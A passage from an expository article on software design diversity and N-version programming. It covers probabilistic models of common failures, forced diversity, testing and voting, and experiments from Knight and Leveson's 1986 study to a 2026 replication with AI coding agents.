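Because the similarity can't exceed 1, AB is never worse than the worse of AA and BB. An assessor who can't tell how much the methods differ can therefore err on the side of caution by assuming both versions came from the less favourable one. Salako likewise recommends that cautious assessors use the Eckhardt–Lee assumptions, because there is no obvious way to measure how far a real project departs from them.

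### Sharing methods among more than two versions

Some systems have more versions than there are suitable methodologies. In a 1-out-of-n system, a single working version is enough. For such systems, Littlewood and Miller found that, all else being equal, it is best to use every available methodology and spread the versions across them as evenly as possible. With five versions and methodologies A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC.

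The model assumes, as before, that the teams develop their versions separately. "All things being equal" is a form of indifference, under which exchanging the labels A and B throughout a design doesn't change its expected pfd. Given that condition, the proof is nearly the same as for two versions. On every demand,

θAθBθC(θA − θB)² ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out and averaging over demands gives

AAABC + ABBBC ≥ 2 × AABBC.

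The two designs on the left differ only in that A and B are swapped, so under indifference they are equally good, and AABBC can't be worse than either.

For example, suppose there are three equally common classes of demand, and each methodology has a failure probability of 0.4 on a different class and 0.1 on the other two. In a million demands, five A versions all fail together 3,420 times. Three A versions, one B and one C (AAABC) all fail together 240 times, and two A, two B and one C (AABBC) do so 120 times. Most of the improvement comes from using all three methodologies, but spreading the versions more evenly across them halves the remaining joint failures.

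Without label-for-label indifference, the inequality still implies that AABBC is at least as good as the average of AAABC and ABBBC. Salako proves a similar result for a manager with N methodologies, N versions and no reason to favour any assignment. Using each methodology once gives an expected pfd no worse than the average over all assignments that repeat one. For three versions there are 27 assignments, of which 6 use each methodology once and the other 21 repeat at least one.

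If every version's methodology were picked at random, each version's probability of failing on a given demand would be the average of the N difficulties, and the probability that all N versions fail would be that average raised to the power N. If each methodology is used once instead, the probability that all N fail is the product of the difficulties, which is never larger than their average raised to the power N. These results don't carry over to majority voting, for which Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule that a project could check in practice.

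### A methodology as a list of decisions

So far a methodology has been a set of probabilities that nobody can write down, but a manager controls decisions about languages, algorithms, test methods and so on. Littlewood and Miller therefore also described a methodology as the sequence of options chosen in those decisions, and asked when different decisions should lead to different failures.

Feldt (1998), in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, describes the Littlewood–Miller model for decisions with two possible outcomes. Each methodology is a string of zeros and ones, and the difference between two methodologies is the number of positions where their strings differ. Littlewood and Miller proved that, under three conditions, the more decisions two methodologies differ on, the less likely the versions built with them are, on average, to fail together.

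The decisions must be logically unrelated, so that making one doesn't constrain another. A project would break this condition if, for instance, one of its two languages worked with only one of its two test methods. A manager can satisfy this condition more easily than the other two, by choosing which decisions to vary.

The decisions must also contribute to common failures through different causes, without interacting. Among the programs that fail on a given demand, knowing a team's language should not help predict its test method. Feldt gives a plausible case that would violate this condition, in which teams choose between C and Java and also choose whether to test with a tool that detects memory errors. Java manages memory automatically and C doesn't, so the tool would probably prevent many more failures in C programs.

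Finally, the manager must be indifferent between designs that differ only in their labels. All pairs built with a single methodology must have the same expected pfd, whichever methodology it is, and all pairs whose two methodologies differ in one decision must have the same expected pfd as each other.

To see how the conditions work together, take two languages and two test methods. If the decisions are unrelated and don't interact, the difficulty of a demand is a language factor multiplied by a test factor. Call the language factors a₁ and a₂ and the test factors b₁ and b₂; all four can vary from demand to demand. Two versions in different languages, both tested by the first method, have an expected pfd of E[a₁a₂b₁²]. If both teams use the second test method, it is E[a₁a₂b₂²]. If the test methods differ as well, it is E[a₁a₂b₁b₂]. Since

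a₁a₂(b₁ − b₂)² ≥ 0,

the pair that differs in both decisions is at least as good as the average of the two pairs that differ only in language. Indifference makes those two pairs equal, so varying both decisions can't be worse than varying the language alone. The same argument, with the factors exchanged, covers varying the test method alone. The step from no differences to one doesn't need the condition about interactions, because it follows from the earlier result for AA, BB and AB.

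Feldt tested these conditions on programs that control the brakes of a runway arresting system, which stops an aircraft by catching it with a cable. He generated them by *genetic programming*, a search method that repeatedly tests a population of programs and recombines parts of the best ones. He defined seven decisions, including which variables the programs could use and whether the test cases used during the search were evenly spaced or random. He varied these decisions to make 29 methodologies, generated 15 programs with each, and ran all 435 programs on the same 10,000 test cases.

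The condition about interactions held exactly on about 74% of the test cases that caused failures, although this figure includes cases where the ratio was zero over zero, so there was nothing to measure. Indifference never held. Two programs built the same way failed together on 3.7% to 6.4% of test cases, depending on the methodology. The theorem predicts that every pair with more differences does at least as well as every pair with fewer, but this strict order failed for all 21 combinations of two decisions that Feldt examined. Leaving out the test cases where decisions interacted didn't restore the order, so he attributed the failure mostly to the lack of indifference.

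The group averages followed the predicted order. Pairs failed together on 5.09% of test cases when no decisions differed, 4.82% when one differed and 4.76% when two did. The total reduction was only about 6%, though, and most of it came from the first difference. Choosing a good methodology mattered more. The best pair built by a single methodology failed together on 3.71% of test cases, less often than any pair that differed in one decision. These were small programs for one application, with much higher failure rates than anyone would accept in a real arresting system, so the size of the gain may not carry over to software that people write.

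Littlewood and Strigini had a related worry about counting differences. If using different algorithms already makes two teams' problems as different as they can be, also requiring different design methods would achieve nothing more, and might do harm by forcing one team to use an inferior or unfamiliar method. Counting differences also treats all decisions as equally important. They mention a rigorous measure of how far apart two methodologies are, but say that nobody can estimate it in practice.

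Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) apply the theory to machine learning in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*. They cite Littlewood and Miller's three conditions as a reason to build image classifiers that rely on different parts of a picture. They point out that a neural network's design choices aren't made explicitly but emerge from its architecture, training data and training method. That makes the conditions harder to check than for a choice between C and Java. Their summary of the model goes too far in concluding that methodologies with different difficulty functions will have negatively correlated failures. The methodology with failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.18 and the one with 0.06 and 0.14 have different difficulty functions, but the covariance is positive (+0.0032).

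### Hardware and different sensors

The same algebra applies to hardware. In Littlewood's extension, the operating environment takes the place of the demand, so two identical pumps behave like two versions from one methodology. Two pumps of different designs behave like versions from two different methodologies. If heat damages one design and vibration damages the other, their failures could be less correlated, or even negatively correlated. Hughes had already published a similar model of physical failures in 1987.

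Littlewood and colleagues applied the same reasoning to *functional diversity*, in which the channels of a protection system measure different things. One channel might shut down a reactor based on temperature and the other based on pressure. Engineers often consider this stronger protection than two programs reading the same inputs, and sometimes assume from it that the channels fail independently.

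The model supports using different measurements, but not the assumption that the channels will then fail independently. A single event in the plant produces both the temperatures and the pressures, so each channel has its own difficulty function over the same set of events. If events that are hard to handle using temperature also tend to be hard using pressure, the covariance is positive. Littlewood and colleagues think this is likely. Different sensors are a good defence against two sensors breaking in the same way, but separate evidence is needed to establish whether the programs behind them go wrong during the same events.

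## Conditions under which forced diversity fails to help

### A weak second method

A manager who forces diversity hopes for negative covariance, but negative covariance doesn't guarantee a good pair. Suppose again that demands fall into two equally common classes:

| Probability of failure | Class 1 | Class 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A version | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| One B version | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
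| Two A versions, both failing | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| Two B versions, both failing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| One A and one B version, both failing | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

A teams find class 2 harder, and B teams find class 1 harder. An A version and a B version fail together with probability 0.003, compared with 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 if they failed independently, so their covariance is −0.001. Two A versions have a positive covariance but fail together only a sixth as often as the mixed pair.

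Covariance compares a pair with independent versions of the same quality, and B versions are so poor that doing better than independence helps little. When an A version fails, the demand has a 75% chance of belonging to class 2, where B versions are more reliable. A B version still has a 15% chance of failing on the same demand, compared with 2.5% for a second A version.

B can be a useful partner for A even if it is less reliable. If B versions failed with probability 0.045 on class 1 and 0.015 on class 2, they would fail 1.5 times as often as A versions. But an A version and a B version would both fail with probability 0.00045, slightly lower than for two A versions. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the best pair may include none of the best individual methods. For example, suppose C fails with probability 0.001 on class 1 and 0.049 on class 2, and D has the reverse probabilities.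 Both are less reliable than A on average, but a C version and a D version fail together only about a tenth as often as two A versions.

Experimenters can separate quality from diversity more easily than managers can. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of programs written by people and by language models. They matched the average pfds of different groups, such as programs in different languages, before pairing programs across them. A manager has to accept whatever reliability each method gives. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly distinguishes quality from diversity in majority voting. Weak programs may fail fairly independently and still be unreliable together, while strong programs with highly correlated failures may be reliable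 but gain little from voting.

All this counts against forced diversity only if the manager has good reason to think B is much worse. Otherwise the mixed pair is still the better choice by the coin-toss argument, because choosing between AA and BB at random gives an expected pfd of about 0.025, eight times AB's.

### Majority voting

Forced diversity can also do harm when all the methods are equally reliable, if the system takes a vote. Suppose there are three equally common classes of demand:

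| Probability of failure | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A version | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 |
| One B version | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| One C version | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Majority of three A versions | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Majority of one A, one B and one C version | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Three copies of a single program would fail with probability 0.60, so in this example each step towards diversity makes the vote more likely to fail. Littlewood and colleagues mention that examples with this ordering exist.

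A 1-out-of-3 system built from the same three versions, one from each method, never fails, because every class has a method that always handles it. A 1-out-of-3 system of three A versions fails with probability 0.486.

Both systems use the same programs and differ only in adjudication. Using all three methods ensures that at least one version is right on every demand. That is enough for a 1-out-of-3 system, but in a vote the other two versions can overrule the correct one. Three A versions do better in a vote because they are all correct on class 3.

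Software this unreliable would not be used in a critical system. If we replace 0.9 with a smaller probability p, the mixed vote fails with probability p² and the vote among three A versions fails with probability ⅔(3p² − 2p³). The mixed vote fails less often whenever p is below 0.75. When p is 0.01, the mixed vote fails 100 times in a million demands, compared with 199 times for the vote among A versions.

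A little algebra shows when mixing is safe. Let a, b and c be the difficulties of one demand under the three methods. Take the average failure probability of the three single-method votes and subtract that of the mixed vote. The result is

½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²] × [1 − ⅔(a + b + c)].

The first factor can't be negative, and the second is negative only if the average of the three difficulties is more than ½. So if that average is at most ½ on every demand, and the three single-method votes are equally good, mixing the methods can't make the vote worse. The same limit of ½ ensures that voting does no harm in the Eckhardt–Lee model.

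### Influences that reach both teams

The analysis so far assumes that the two versions are drawn independently, each from its own methodology. In *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) drop this assumption. They use the term *influence* for anything that affects a project and may vary unpredictably. A common influence affects both teams, for example when a manager corrects the specification, uses the same test cases for both versions or moves the deadline.

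Once the values of all the common influences are fixed, the versions are independent draws again. Let E stand for the common influences, and θA(x, e) for the difficulty of demand x for A teams when E has the value e. Then

P(both fail on x, given e) = θA(x, e) θB(x, e).

Nobody knows at the start of a project what values the influences will take. Averaging over them gives

P(both fail on x) = θA(x) θB(x) + Cov(θA(x, E), θB(x, E)).

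The two versions therefore no longer fail independently even on a known demand. If the A version fails on x, the project probably went badly in some way that matters for x, and the B team may have had the same bad luck. Averaging over demands adds a third term to the Littlewood–Miller formula:

P(both fail on X) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + the average over demands of Cov(θA(x, E), θB(x, E)).

For example, suppose that a demand has a difficulty of 0.1 for a team with enough time and 0.3 for a team that has to rush, and that each team has an even chance of having to rush:

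| Which teams have to rush | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Each team separately, by chance | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Always exactly one | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Salako and Strigini prove three theorems about such choices. The simplest says that if two teams follow identical processes, replacing a common influence with two separate ones, each with the same probabilities as before, never raises the pair's expected pfd. In the example, this moves the project from the top row to the middle row. Sharing the influence adds the variance of the difficulty to the probability that both fail (here 0.01), and separating it removes that variance. Generating random test cases separately for each version would have this effect, and so would choosing each version's compiler separately from the same range.

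The benefit of forced diversity depends on each version keeping its original probabilities of failure. Cancelling a shared round of testing, for example, removes a common influence on two programs but will probably make both worse.

If the teams follow different processes, a covariance replaces the variance. Separating the influence is then guaranteed to be safe if this covariance is zero or positive for every demand, whatever values the other influences take. That is plausible for a deadline, since extra time should make every demand easier for both teams. But the manager may not be able to separate the deadlines without changing something else. For example, buying one version off the shelf would free it from the project's deadline, but that program might be better or worse than one written for the job.

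The remaining theorem extends Littlewood and Miller's result about indifference. If two versions from one process have the same expected pfd as two from another, using one version from each is at least as good, even when common influences affect both teams. The proof again uses the fact that (θA − θB)² can't be negative, but averages it over influences as well as demands.

The bottom row of the table shows that if the covariance is negative, the common influence *improves* the pair, and isolating the teams would make it worse. A manager might therefore want to create influences that help one team whenever they hinder the other. Salako and Strigini suggest letting the teams choose their own algorithms, provided they choose different ones. More generally, the manager could watch both teams and keep adjusting one development to make it as different as possible from the other, instead of only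 setting differences at the start.

None of the theorems shows how much the teams should talk to each other. Salako and Strigini object to Boeing's reasoning on the 777, arguing that a project can choose a middle ground between complete isolation and no diversity. But the best compromise depends on probabilities that developers seldom know.

### Testing that makes versions more alike

Testing is a common influence that managers can control. Popov and Littlewood assume that testers notice every failure and that programmers then repair every fault behind it without adding new ones. Let ζ(x) be the difficulty of demand x after testing, averaged over all the test suites that testers might use. If two versions from one methodology get separately chosen suites, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they get the same suite, the probability is

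ζ(x)² + the variance of the difficulty of x from one suite to another.

Suppose that a demand has a difficulty of 0.2 before testing, and that half of all suites would expose the fault responsible in any version that has it:

| Testing | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| The same suite for both | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| A separate suite for each | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Two suites, both run on each version | 0.05 | 0.01 |

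Running the same suite on both versions halves the failure probability of each version and of the pair, but it also makes their failures more alike. Before testing, both versions fail together on this demand exactly as often as independence predicts. After testing, they fail together twice as often as independence predicts from their new, lower failure probabilities.

If each version can go through only one suite, separate suites are better. But once two suites exist, both can be run on both versions, which can't make the pair worse. Popov and Littlewood recommend this when test cases are expensive to create but cheap to run, and separate suites when running them is the main expense. They think that in most projects both are expensive, and their model doesn't determine which approach is better then.

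With forced diversity, the variance again becomes a covariance. If that covariance were negative, testing both members of a pair on a shared suite would produce a better pair than using separate suites, and would also cost less. Popov and Littlewood could not say what kind of testing would make it negative.

*Back-to-back testing* can remove the benefit of having a second version. Testers run both versions on the same cases and investigate whenever the outputs differ. They don't need to know the right answer in advance, but they miss any fault that makes both versions give the same wrong answer. Suppose each version fails on ten demands, and three of these are the same for both. If the versions always give identical wrong answers on those three, even exhaustive back-to-back testing removes only the other faults. Each version then fails on three demands instead of ten, but the pair fails on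 the same three as before, and the second version no longer prevents any failures. This is Popov and Littlewood's worst case. If the wrong answers always differ, back-to-back testing works as well as testing against a perfect reference.

Popov and Littlewood suggest treating a clarification sent to all teams as a shared test suite that affects a few demands. A mistaken instruction, by contrast, makes every version fail on the demands it concerns. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Bishop identified ambiguities and omissions in specifications as an important source of common faults.

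### From the average pair to the delivered pair

All these theorems compare averages over the pairs a project might produce, but the customer gets one pair. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) use data from Knight and Leveson's experiment to show how far a single pair can differ from the average. They paired each of nine programs written at the University of Virginia with each of 18 written at the University of California, Irvine. Across a million test cases, the average pair failed 64 times less often than the average single program, but 30 times more often than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

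Few of the 162 pairs resembled that average. In 72 pairs, at least one program never failed, and in another 54, both programs failed but never on the same case. The other 36 pairs produced all the joint failures. A pair picked at random would therefore probably have had no joint failures in the test, even though failures were strongly correlated on average.

The benefit of a second version also depends on whether the customer needs a low chance of failure on each demand or a system that never fails. Of the single programs, 78% failed at least once, compared with 22% of the pairs. If the programs and pairs with no observed failures would never fail, a second version makes a system 64 times less likely to fail on the next demand, but only 3.5 times less likely ever to fail over a very long life.

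In a hypothetical case from Littlewood and colleagues, adding a second version only halves the average probability of failure on demand (pfd), from 0.001 to 0.0005, but it lowers the pfd that a developer can promise with 99% confidence from 0.01 to 0.001. This would happen if the better programs tended to share their faults while the extra faults in the worse programs affected different demands.

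Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, turned from the average pair to a specific one. For two finished programs πA and πB, with pfds PA and PB, the scores of 0 and 1 take the place of the difficulty functions:

P(both fail on X) = PA PB + Cov(υ(πA, X), υ(πB, X)).

The methods that produced the programs no longer appear in the formula. All that matters is how far the two failure sets overlap, which an assessor can't observe directly. But an assessor can often test each program separately in different modes of operation, as in this invented example:

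| | Start-up (10% of demands) | Normal running (90%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A fails | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00109 |
| Program B fails | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Product of the two | 0.00002 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000021 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00029 |

Multiplying the two overall pfds gives an estimate of 1.2 joint failures per million demands. Multiplying within each mode and then averaging gives 2.1, because it accounts for program A doing much worse during start-up. Demands within a mode probably still vary in difficulty, so the true figure is likely to be higher. Littlewood and colleagues therefore propose this calculation as a "claim limit", the lowest pfd that a regulator should let a developer claim from such evidence.

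The pair's failure rate also has an upper limit, because in each mode the pair can't fail more often than its better program. Here the limit is 290 joint failures per million demands, about a quarter of the rate for either program alone, since each program is the better one in a different mode. Popov and Strigini, with John May and Silke Kuball, later developed ways to estimate upper and lower bounds for a specific pair. In this example the upper bound is more than a hundred times the lower one, so a developer who wanted to claim a pfd near the lower bound would still have to test the pair itself.

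### Forced diversity as insurance

Another argument for forced diversity doesn't depend on the methods producing different faults. Suppose a customer sets a maximum pfd. Let qA be the probability that a version developed by method A exceeds it, and qB the same for method B. A 1-out-of-2 pair can't have a higher pfd than its better version, so it exceeds the maximum only if both versions do. If the developments are independent, the probability of this is at most qA × qB, however many demands both versions fail on.

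Popov and colleagues compare this with letting each team choose its own method. If each team chooses A with probability α, the pair misses the requirement with probability at most

[αqA + (1 − α)qB]².

Suppose that A is the better method, and let k be qA/qB. Requiring one version from each method gives the lower limit unless

α > 1/(1 + √k).

The right-hand side is never below ½, so teams that choose the better method half the time can't beat the rule. For example, suppose qA is 0.02 and qB is 0.20. Requiring both methods limits the risk of an inadequate pair to 0.4%. If the teams choose at random, the limit is 1.2%, and if they always choose B, it is 4%. To beat the rule, they would have to choose A more than 76% of the time. At 90%, their limit would be 0.14%.

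The rule works as insurance because it guarantees that the pair includes one version from the better method, even if nobody knows which method that is. It requires a true 1-out-of-2 system and independent developments, so that a bad result from one team doesn't make a bad result from the other more likely. Unlike the theorems about indifference, it doesn't require the two methods to be equally good. The rule compares upper limits on the risk, and the actual risks may differ by more or less than those limits do.

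A manager with strong evidence that A is better must choose between two A versions and a mixed pair. Two A versions have a worst-case limit of qA², or 0.04% in the example, a tenth of the mixed pair's. But choosing them gives up the possible benefit of different methods producing different faults, and no theory predicts how large that benefit would be.

Popov and colleagues give an example from programs written for an online programming problem. Among programs with a pfd of at most 0.01, 45 of 217 written in C were faulty, but only 3 of 29 written in Pascal. When they paired a C program with a Pascal program, 1.6% of pairs had a failure in common, compared with 2.3% when they drew both programs from the whole collection. Forcing diversity helped because every pair included a Pascal program, which was less likely to be faulty. It did not make the faults more different. Among pairs in which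 both programs were faulty, 24% of the mixed-language pairs had no failures in common, compared with 40% of the others. Pairing two different Pascal programs would have done better still, since both would have been faulty in less than 1% of pairs, although three faulty programs are very little evidence about Pascal.

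## What experiments with multiple program versions found

The theory explains why versions might fail together, but not how often real ones do. Measuring that requires many versions of one program and enough test cases to observe rare failures. The best-known experiment used students as programmers. In 2026 researchers repeated it with AI coding agents and deliberately varied how each version was produced.

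### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each write a version of the same program. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It took up to 100 points from a radar and checked fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It combined the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results. A version failed if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

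The students all wrote in Pascal from one specification and agreed not to discuss the work, but they could consult any books. Any diversity among their programs was therefore natural. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because testing with a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

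They then ran every program on a million new cases, which they equated to about twenty years of use. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed 9,656 times, about half of all the failures in the experiment.

To test independence, they supposed that version i fails on any case with probability pᵢ, whatever the other versions do. The probability that no version fails is then

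P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one version fails is a similar sum, and 1 − P₀ − P₁ is the probability that two or more fail. At the observed failure rates, two or more versions would be expected to fail on about 126 cases in a million. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 cases, and eight failed on two of those. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance could not explain it.

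As Salako points out, this result concerns 27 particular programs, not the average that the Eckhardt–Lee theorem describes.

Littlewood and colleagues report that voting still helped, with the average 2-out-of-3 system ten times more reliable than the average single version. The gain appears even larger in the published failure counts, which fall from an average of 702 per million cases to about 37. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been only about one. Some three-version systems, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

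### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. When they asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

However, the same mistake did not always produce the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it fail in borderline cases. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Another mistake was forgetting that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. It caused 231 failures in one program and 37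 in another, and the first program failed on every case where the second did.

In an earlier experiment with reactor software, Bishop identified *error masking* as one reason unrelated mistakes cause joint failures. Suppose a program should answer "yes" if at least one of several conditions holds. If it gets one condition wrong, its answer will be wrong only when all the other conditions are false. Whether they are false depends on the input, so the mistakes in two different programs tend to become visible on the same inputs.

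For example, suppose that the other conditions are all false on a tenth of inputs, and that each program independently makes an internal error with probability e. Each program then visibly fails with probability 0.1e, and both fail with probability 0.1e². This is ten times the probability if visible failures were independent, which would be 0.1e × 0.1e = 0.01e². In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the excess comes from variation in difficulty, since the inputs that hide the error have a difficulty of zero.

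The launch interceptor task has many such either-or conditions. Bishop calculated that masking could make joint failures ten or a hundred times more common than if versions failed independently, and suggested that the task might be close to a worst case. But masking can't fully explain dependent failures, because experimenters also found them in programs that offered little scope for masking.

### Ambiguous specifications

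In most of the early experiments that Bishop reviewed, the main cause of common faults was an incomplete or ambiguous specification. Testing also tended to miss these faults. In one experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, specification problems caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. Every fault that the final tests exposed came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. But the teams did not always guess the same way about what the requirements meant, and five of these faults appeared in only one program, while two appeared in two.

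Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from an unclear or incomplete requirement in their specification. Another research group had already used an earlier version and run into ambiguities, which Knight and Leveson removed. If their judgment was right, improving the specification would not have prevented the joint failures.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming properly. They said the student programmers had worked too casually, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the task was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis predicted that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

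In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those of their critics. Their average version failed on 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% in an experiment by John Kelly and Avizienis. They conceded that this comparison might be unfair, because Kelly may have chosen difficult test cases. They added that the 200 cases were only an entry check for the experiment, and that the students had already tested their own programs.

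The critics' best evidence was a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams wrote flight control software in six languages. Among 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But the published results included no failure rates or test of independence, so they could not contradict Knight and Leveson's finding. Later testing found five more faults, including another identical pair. The numbers are small, but they suggest that ordinary testing may remove faults unique to one version and leave those shared by several.

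Knight and Leveson also objected to the study's 64-page specification, which prescribed many of the algorithms. The critics had kept teams from misreading the requirements partly by telling them how to write the program, which made the programs more alike. Knight and Leveson's own specification was six pages long because they had deliberately left out anything about algorithms.

As the critics had argued, a more careful process could greatly reduce the number of shared faults. Bishop describes a later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell in which twelve flight control programs went through two demanding acceptance tests. After the first test, the average three-version system was about 13 times more reliable than the average single program. After the second, eleven of the twelve programs had no known faults. But it was mostly the individual programs that had improved, and the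 results did not show that the remaining failures were independent. A group that included Kelly also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent after analysing twenty programs written for NASA by teams from four universities.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that their programs did not fail independently. They did not say that nobody should use N-version programming, though it would not have been their first choice for improving safety.

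### Looking for negative correlation

Littlewood and Miller used experimental data to estimate the correlation that their model depends on. According to Littlewood and colleagues, they found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data. They found a negative one in a contrived case, an error-seeding experiment in which Knight and Paul Ammann studied programs with deliberately planted faults. That estimate used 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. Planted faults are weak evidence about the mistakes programmers actually make, and no ordinary project would have so many versions to analyse.

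Among the 27 student programs, Salako reports, every pair that failed together at all had a positive correlation. This is less surprising than it sounds. For two finished programs,

covariance = P(both fail) × P(both work) − P(only A fails) × P(only B fails).

When programs are reliable, P(both work) is close to 1 and the other three probabilities are tiny. If two programs each fail 700 times in a million and their failures are independent, they would fail together about 0.5 times in a million, so a single shared failure makes the correlation positive. In practice, the correlation between such programs is negative only if they share no failures.

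Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, applied the Littlewood–Miller model to the twenty NASA programs. These programs calculate an aircraft's acceleration from a set of sensors, some of which may have broken. Walker and Caglayan treated each of the four universities where teams had written the programs as a different methodology, and did the same for the three sites that had certified them.

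When they treated the twenty programs as a sample from a much larger population, combining versions from different sites gave a modest improvement over choosing versions without regard to site. When they considered only systems that could be built from the twenty actual programs, it made practically no difference. They were not surprised, because the experiment had required all the sites to use some of the same methods. Putting teams in different places is a weak way of forcing diversity if the teams work in much the same way.

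### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Coding agents make it possible to vary methods much more widely. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus gave the launch interceptor task to five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) using a total of 23 language models. They asked for one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust from each model, for a total of 69 attempts.

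The replication used the original specification, the 200-case acceptance test and the million further cases, but checked the results against a new reference program. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers.

The agents' programs were more reliable individually than the students' programs, but groups of them were less reliable. In this table, the failure counts are per million cases, and the averages for pairs and the students' expected joint failures follow from the published counts:

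| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the average version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if versions failed independently | 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures of the average pair | 13 | 57 |
| Failures of the average three-version vote | 37 | 131 |

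The failure rates are not strictly comparable, because Knight and Leveson generated test cases from a profile that people at Boeing considered realistic, while Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the possible inputs. Still, the relative gain from adding versions was much smaller for the agents. An average pair of student programs failed together about 54 times less often than one program failed alone, compared with about 7 times less often for the agents' programs.

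Pairs of the students' programs failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicts, and pairs of the agents' programs about 550 times as often. The agents' programs look less dependent than the students' in the test that found 429 joint failures against an expected 115, but that test counts a case once, whether two versions fail on it or twenty.

### One mistake in eighteen programs

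The published totals show how this happened. Of the 1,128 possible pairs of versions, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Only 21 versions failed at all, and they can form 121 such pairs only if sixteen versions share one set of failures, which makes 120 pairs, and two versions share another. The results for three-version votes imply that two more versions failed on every input that the sixteen failed on, and on others. So eighteen of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. Another two versions shared ten failures, and the last faulty version shared none.

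The eighteen programs made the same mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program must calculate the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle greater than 90 degrees, when the circumcircle is too large.

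The smallest circle around the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) has a radius of 2, because the two outer points are 4 apart and the third lies between them. The circumcircle, which passes through all three points, has a radius of 4.25. A program that uses the circumcircle to check whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 3 will wrongly answer no.

It seems that a clearer specification would have helped very little, as Knight and Leveson thought in 1986. Ron and colleagues conclude that the common faults come from weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis mostly doesn't support this. The requirement about circles is clear, and the programs got the geometry wrong. Ron and colleagues did find one real ambiguity in how to measure an angle, which matters when the program rounds numbers before comparing them, but it can explain at most ten of the 429 joint failures.

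The difficulty function shows why voting did so little against the shared mistake. On each of the 419 inputs, 18 of the 48 versions fail, so the estimated difficulty is 0.375. A vote among three randomly chosen versions fails on such an input 31% of the time. The average version had 387 failures, about 157 of them on these inputs. Voting reduced those 157 only to about 131, but it removed almost all of the other 230 because the versions shared hardly any of them.

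Most of those 230 came from one very unreliable program. It accounted for 56% of all the failures in the experiment, and a program like that had only about a 12% chance of passing the acceptance test. Without it, the average version would have failed 173 times and the average three-version vote 123 times. The reduction from 387 to 131 is real, but much of it depends on that program having passed the test by luck.

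A larger vote would have done better. A majority of all 48 versions would have been right every time, because fewer than half failed on any single input. But if 25 versions had shared the mistake instead of 18, the majority would have been wrong on all 419 inputs.

### Whether agent and language made a difference

Because Ron and colleagues required different agents, models and languages, this is a test of forced diversity, with each combination as a separate methodology.

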